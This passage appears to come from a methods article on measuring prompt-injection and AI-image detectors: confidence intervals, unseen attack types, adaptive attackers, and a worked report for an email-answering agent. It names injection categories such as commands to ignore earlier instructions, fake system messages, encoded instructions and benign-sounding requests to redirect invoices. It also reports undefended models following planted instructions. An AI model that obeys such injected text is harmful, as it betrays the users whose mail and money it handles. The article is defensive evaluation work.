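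The recall measured on the worst type also tends to be too low by chance. If ten types all had a true recall of 90% and the test included 20 attacks of each, the lowest measured recall would average about 79%. Larger samples per type reduce this bias. To get intervals that hold for all ten types at once, the tester can apply the Bonferroni correction by calculating each one at 99.5% confidence.

### Leaving out and resampling whole types

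A developer can simulate a new type of attack by leaving a known one out of training and testing on it. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. When he trained and tested a probe on different prompts from the same datasets, its AUC was 0.996. When he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, with an interval of 0.911 to 0.915. This drop of 8.4 points was much larger than the sampling error, which was a fraction of a point. Across the four language models he tried, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

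One likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a detector can often label a prompt correctly by identifying its dataset. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this is the cause, because removing the suspicious features he identified barely changed the result.

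Leaving a whole category of attack out of the training data is usually a harder test. It lowered the AUC by a further 2.8 points. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the two datasets of such requests are similar, so training on one had helped with the other. Accuracy on injections in documents hardly changed. The method requires retraining the detector, so a buyer can't apply it to a finished product.

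Resampling whole attack types, a cluster bootstrap with types as the clusters, makes the confidence interval reflect the variation between types. In the example with ten types, about 35% of resamples leave out the tenth type, and others include it two or three times. The middle 95% of the recalls runs from 70% to 100%, compared with 88% to 92% when the tester resamples individual attacks.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the bootstrap is unreliable with only ten clusters. Each type here is either always or never caught, so the test amounts to nine successes in ten trials, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval is 55% to nearly 100%. Only testing more types would narrow this interval, and collecting 1,000 attacks of each type instead of 100 would leave it unchanged.

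The same calculation greatly changes Fomin's figures. At a threshold of 0.5, his probe's recall on the six datasets that contain only attacks ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%, with each dataset left out of training when it was tested. If their 23,120 prompts are treated as independent, recall is 75.4%, plus or minus 0.6 points. If the six datasets are treated as the sample instead, average recall is 73%, with an interval from about 51% to 95%. (With six values, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96.) The wider interval is a better guide to recall on a seventh dataset, but only if the seventh comes from a similar process. It may not, because researchers don't publish attack datasets at random and attackers don't choose from them at random.

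### How confidently detectors miss

Some operators plan to block high-scoring inputs, pass low-scoring ones, and send those in between to a person. This works only if missed attacks tend to score close to the threshold. Biswas measured how low they score using severity, which he defines as the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks. Miss rates for the three detectors ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the type of attack, but severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, so the missed attacks scored about 0.01 or less on average.

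Biswas acknowledges that much of this follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model could not have been lower than 0.996. He therefore also checked the scores themselves and found that missed attacks scored, on average, two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

That is better evidence, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Taking square roots would turn a factor of thirty into about five without changing any decision. The AUC doesn't depend on the scale. For ProtectAI v2 on instructions planted in documents, it was 0.42 to 0.44, so attacks tended to score slightly lower than clean documents. A reviewer who started at the threshold and read documents in descending order of score would have to read most of the benign ones to find the attacks.

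ProtectAI v2 missed effective attacks as well as weak ones. When Biswas gave the planted instructions to an undefended language model, the model followed 38% of those the detector had missed and 46% of those the detector had caught, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Images after resizing and compression

People who share an image often resize or compress it for reasons unrelated to detection. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) studied detectors that look for traces of the autoencoder, the component that produces the final pixels in many image generators. One version caught 87.5% of generated images on a standard benchmark at an FPR of 5%. A single resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, reduced the trained versions' recall by 19 to 27 points. A detector that relied more on the content of the image lost at most 8 points. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination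 of five detectors misclassified 106 of 2,000 images. The misclassified images were more heavily compressed, with a median size of 0.257 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.359 for the rest.

How real photographs are resized can determine which detector has the higher recall. On the Synthbuster benchmark, Pandey matched the size of each real photograph to a generated image. His detector's recall was 4.4 points higher than a rival's when he shrank the photographs, but 9.7 points lower when he cropped them. In another benchmark, Chameleon, all the real images are exactly 500 pixels wide but only one of the 11,170 generated images is, so a program that checked only the width would classify nearly every image correctly.

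Pandey's reporting follows much of the advice for attack types. He sets thresholds on separate real images and reports both the average recall and the recall for the worst generator. For Synthbuster, he resamples whole photographs in the bootstrap because each one supplies nine real test images.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, built similar precautions into a competition. They used 42 generators and kept many of the newest out of the training data. They matched the sizes and compression of real and generated images, then distorted half of the test images of both classes with one to five operations each, drawn from the competition's 36 types. They scored clean and distorted images separately. But they ranked entries by AUC, so the winner may not have the highest recall at a low FPR.

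### Attackers who react

Attackers who optimise against a known detector lower its recall, so recall measured on fixed attacks is an upper bound on recall against such attackers. The reduction can be large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences, including PIGuard, on an agent. With one language model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged across defences, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With another model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

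The bound applies to attackers who adapt, but may not hold for live traffic as a whole. If most real attackers copy old attacks from the internet, recall could be higher on live traffic than in a test full of difficult attacks. Researchers differ on how much a fixed test is worth. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls it necessary but of very limited use, while *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes it as valuable as a baseline. A fixed test is enough to reject a detector that misses 98% of the attacks in it.

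An ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover recall against an adaptive attacker, because it assumes random sampling from a population and an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that the detector misses. More rigorous adaptive testing doesn't remove this problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that such tests can't be automated and must be carefully adjusted to each defence. A failed attack may therefore show only that the tester didn't find one that works.

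A tester can still give an interval for a stated procedure. Suppose a team with a fixed budget adapts 1,000 attacks to a detector, which catches 400 of them. The Wilson interval of 37% to 43% is for the detection rate when the same team uses the same methods on similar attacks. If the attacks come from only a few people or methods, those people or methods are the units to resample.

The upper end of that interval also applies to stronger attackers, because they could always use the team's methods. The lower end doesn't apply to them, so without a proof that limits what an attacker can achieve, recall against the best possible attacker could be anywhere from 0% to about 43%. Further testing can only lower the upper end.

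The way a tester counts attacks also matters, because an attacker who can try again needs only one version of a malicious instruction to get through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests trying many attacks on each input and reporting the result of the most successful one. For a detector, this means counting an instruction as caught only if the detector flags every version of it. If each instruction has three versions and the detector flags 90% of the instructions in each version, it may flag all three versions of anywhere from 70% to 90% of the instructions.

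Attackers who adapt don't change the false-positive rate unless the operator responds by lowering the threshold, in which case the operator has to measure the rate again.

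## A complete detection report, worked through

In this invented example, a company has an AI agent that answers customers' emails, and a detector screens each email for prompt injections before the agent reads it. The detector flagged 900 of the 1,000 attacks in its test, so the claim "Our detector catches 90% of attacks" is true, but a buyer needs the rest of the test results to make use of that figure.

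### Stating the use and the FPR

The detector holds back every email it flags until an employee has checked it. The company receives about 10,000 emails a day, and two employees can each check 60 alarms a day. If ten emails a day are attacks and the detector flags nine of them, the employees have time to check 111 false alarms, which is an FPR of 1.1%. The developers set a target of at most 1% and write it down before they score anything. They also name two other FPRs, 0.1% and 5%, at which they will read the ROC curve.

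They state that the FPR is per email, not per task, since the agent may read several emails in one task.

### Describing the data

The benign data are 20,000 customer emails, each from a different sender. The 10,000 from March form the calibration set and the 10,000 from April the test set, so the test also covers how the mail changed from one month to the next. Employees read the highest-scoring emails in both sets to look for attacks that nobody had noticed. If they can't decide whether a test email is an attack, it stays in the test. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that removing uncertain cases from test data biases the result.

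The 1,000 attacks are of five types, and the developers plant all of them in other customer emails from the same two months. If the attacks came from a public collection and the benign emails from the company's mailbox, the detector could score well by telling the two sources apart. Arp and colleagues tested this effect with DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps. When they combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, DREBIN's recall was 96.4%. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, recall fell to 84.6%, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com.

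### Freezing the threshold and testing

With a 5% risk of exceeding the target false-positive rate, the order-statistic rule lets the detector flag 83 of the 10,000 calibration emails. The developers put the threshold just above the 84th-highest score. They record the threshold, the detector's version, how they convert emails to text, and what happens to emails too long for the detector to read in one pass, and then they run the test once.

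| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 100 of 10,000 | 1.00% | 0.82% to 1.21% |
| Recall | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Precision at 1 attack in 100 | | 47.6% | 42.8% to 52.5% |
| Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 | | 8.3% | 6.9% to 9.9% |
| Precision at 1 attack in 10,000 | | 0.9% | 0.7% to 1.1% |

The first two intervals use the Wilson method, which is enough because the threshold was fixed before the test. The precision intervals use the log-odds method. The company doesn't know how common attacks are, so the developers report precision at three possible prevalences.

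The FPR is higher than the 0.83% on the calibration set, but this is not alarming. Even if the April mail were just like the March mail, the detector would flag 100 or more benign emails in about 12% of such tests. The interval extends above 1%, so the developers should report that the test can't confirm that the detector meets its target. If they instead raised the threshold and ran the same emails again, they would be setting the threshold on the test data.

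Recall by attack type is less reassuring than the total:

| Attack type | Flagged | Recall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open commands to ignore earlier instructions | 297 of 300 | 99.0% | 96.1% to 99.7% |
| Text posing as a system message | 240 of 250 | 96.0% | 91.4% to 98.2% |
| Instructions hidden in the email's formatting | 188 of 200 | 94.0% | 88.1% to 97.1% |
| Encoded or translated instructions | 123 of 150 | 82.0% | 72.6% to 88.7% |
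| Instructions worded like ordinary requests | 52 of 100 | 52.0% | 39.4% to 64.3% |

Each of these five intervals has a 99% confidence level, so their joint confidence level is at least 95%. The detector misses about half of the attacks that read like ordinary requests, such as a polite note asking the agent to send future invoices to a new address.

The results on these five types are also little evidence of how well the detector would catch a sixth. Average recall across the five is 85%, and a confidence interval that treats the types as the sample runs from about 61% to above 100%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the upper limit is a sign that five types are too few for this calculation.

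### Drawing the two curves

The ROC plot has a logarithmic FPR axis from 0.01% to 100% and a linear recall axis. Recall is 70% at an FPR of 0.1%, 90% at 1% and 97% at 5%. A dot marks the frozen threshold.

A shaded 95% band surrounds the curve, computed with a stratified bootstrap that resets the threshold in every resample. The band runs from about 64% to 76% recall at an FPR of 0.1%, and from about 88% to 92% at 1%. The caption labels the band as pointwise and lists the three FPRs that the developers named in advance.

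A vertical line at 0.03% marks the lowest FPR that the benign sample is large enough to support. Even if the detector flagged none of the 10,000 benign emails, the upper limit on its FPR would be 0.03%. The curve is dotted and has no band to the left of the line.

The precision-recall plot is captioned "One attack per 1,000 emails; each benign email has a weight of 99.9." Precision is 1.9% at 97% recall, 8.3% at 90% and 41% at 70%. A horizontal line at 0.1% marks the precision of random flagging.

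The developers end the curve at 70% recall, where only ten false positives remain. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, the confidence interval for precision at that point would be 27% to 57%. Stricter thresholds soon leave too few false positives to re-weight.

### Replacing the headline

Two sentences can carry the main results:

> At a threshold set in advance, the detector flagged 90% of 1,000 test attacks (95% interval 88% to 92%) and 1.0% of 10,000 harmless emails (0.8% to 1.2%). It flagged only about half of the attacks that were worded like ordinary requests. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, about one alarm in twelve will be real. Attackers who study the detector will probably get more past it.

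Published summaries can be nearly this complete. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report their auditor's recall of 81.1% together with its FPR, its recall on unseen categories of attack, and the fact that it caught more than half of the attacks made with each of 40 methods. They give no confidence interval or precision there. They mention in the introduction that none of the attackers adapted to the auditor, which would have been worth including in the abstract.

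### What to disclose

Each item in this list prevents a particular mistake.

| Disclose | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The use, and what counts as one input | An FPR of 1% per email means that the detector interrupts 1% of tasks |
| How the developers set the threshold, and on which data | Users will get a recall that the developers found by trying thresholds on the test data |
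| Counts for both classes, including inputs that got no verdict | High recall is enough to show that the detector works |
| Confidence intervals, and the number of independent senders or sources | No false positives in the test means none in use |
| The prevalence behind every precision | Precision will be as high in use as in the test |
| Recall by attack type | The detector catches 90% of every kind of attack |
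| Where both classes came from, who labelled them, and any overlap with the training data | The detector recognises attacks, when it may only recognise their source |
| The exact version, the processing of inputs and any length limit | The result still holds after an update, or for the last page of a long email |
| Whether anyone adapted the attacks to the detector | Nine out of ten attempts by a determined attacker will fail |

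### Existing guidance

Medical researchers have had such a list since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items for studies of diagnostic tests. The items include the test's intended use, the cut-off and whether the researchers chose it in advance, the planned sample size, a table of counts, and confidence intervals.

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain the reason for each item. They want counts as well as percentages because authors fairly often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity. Their example is a study of whether driving over speed bumps hurts people with appendicitis. The bumps hurt 33 of the 34 patients with appendicitis (97% recall), but also 21 of the 30 without it (70% FPR).

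STARD also includes an item on how severe the disease was in the patients tested, which corresponds to recall by attack type. Cohen and colleagues cite exercise tests for coronary disease, whose sensitivity was 39% in patients with one diseased vessel and 77% in those with three. A study with mostly severe cases would overstate the test's sensitivity for mild ones, just as a test set full of open commands would overstate the email detector's recall.

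Writing for security researchers, Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in each. The pitfalls include setting thresholds on test data, reporting a single performance figure, ignoring the base rate and assuming that attackers won't adapt. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises researchers to read the list before designing an experiment.

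None of the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list concerns confidence intervals or sample size. They claim that only the precision-recall curve conveys a detector's true performance in an example with one attack per hundred benign inputs. But Richardson and colleagues pointed out that readers can calculate the same precision from the ROC curve and the prevalence.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review of 72 papers on language models in security and software engineering. They looked for nine pitfalls, most of them created or made worse by language models, and found at least one in every paper. The most common, failing to identify the exact model, was present in 53 papers, none of which discussed it. Another pitfall is overlap between training and test data. When they added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a model that finds vulnerable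 code, its F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11. Another is cutting off inputs that are too long. About half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the limit for many of the models they reviewed.

Their experiment on model versions strongly supports that part of the disclosure list, and also shows why the other parts matter. They ran the same hate-speech detector on three OpenAI models that a paper might loosely call "GPT-4". Recall was 82% with one and 41% with another. Their table gives accuracy, precision and recall but no FPR. The smallest test set that fits all nine percentages has 156 hateful tweets and 260 normal ones, which lets us work out the FPR.

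| Model | Hateful tweets flagged, of 156 | Recall | Normal tweets flagged, of 260 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 128 | 82.1% | 19 | 7.3% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 64 | 41.0% | 3 | 1.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 96 | 61.5% | 13 | 5.0% |

The model with half the recall also had about a sixth of the false positives, so at least part of the difference is a change of operating point, which Evertz and colleagues describe as a higher threshold for hate. We don't know how much of the difference would remain at equal FPRs. The 1.2% comes from only three tweets and has an interval of 0.2% to 3.3%.

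The three sets of guidance cover different parts of the disclosure list:

| Item | Bossuyt and colleagues (STARD) | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and unit | Use only | In part | No |
| Origin of the threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts for both classes | Yes | No | No |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Prevalence | In part, through the counts | Yes | No |
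| Recall by attack type | Yes, as severity of disease | No | No |
| Sources, labels and overlap | Sources and labels | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version and processing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adaptive attackers | No | Yes | No |

All three lists cover where the data came from and whether the labels are right. Most of the gaps have an obvious explanation. STARD doesn't need to cover adaptive attackers because a disease can't study a test and try to evade it, and Evertz and colleagues meant to add to earlier lists like the one by Arp and colleagues. But a security researcher who fully followed both security lists could still publish a recall without a confidence interval.

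Publishing a reporting checklist does not ensure that researchers follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five mentioned following STARD. Making the checklist compulsory may help more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found that 12 of 39 articles (31%) in the journal *Radiology* stated their objectives and hypotheses in 2015, compared with 16 of 27 (59%) in 2019, after the journal had made STARD mandatory. These samples are small, so the interval for the improvement runs from roughly 5 to 52 percentage points, and other things may have changed in those four years.

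### A small team with 300 benign examples

A small team can still report a good deal, especially if the detector comes with a default threshold. The team can then use all 300 benign examples for the test. What it can claim about the FPR depends on the number of false positives:

| False positives in 300 | Measured FPR | What the team can report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | The FPR is at most 1.0%, with 95% confidence |
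| 3 | 1% | The FPR is between 0.2% and 2.9% |
| 30 | 10% | The FPR is between 7% and 14%, far too high for the email company |

Recall at the default threshold doesn't depend on the benign examples, so the team can measure it precisely with enough attacks. With no observed false positives and a recall of 90%, the team can also report that precision would be at least about 8% if one example in 1,000 were an attack. It should not report recall at an FPR of 0.1%, because 300 benign examples are too few to locate that threshold.

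The 300 examples also need to be independent. In Liu's study, Horizon-Labs and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean tool outputs. If the outputs were independent, the upper limit on the FPR would be 0.9%, which would support a claim of at most 1%. But the outputs came from only 97 tasks, and if those from the same task always got the same verdict, the limit would be 3.0%.

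Without a default threshold, the team has to split its 300 examples between calibration and testing. If it uses 150 for calibration, the order-statistic rule can guarantee an FPR of at most 5% by setting the threshold so that the detector flags two of them. On the other 150, three false positives would give a measured FPR of 2.0%, with an interval of 0.4% to 5.7%. A 1% target isn't feasible, because calibration alone would take 299 examples.

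The team may be able to get more benign data with little labelling by running the frozen detector on live emails without blocking any. If it flags 100 of 10,000, someone has to read only those 100 to separate the false alarms from the real attacks. As long as attacks are rare, dividing the number of false alarms by 10,000 gives a close estimate of the FPR. The team still has to use the test to estimate recall.
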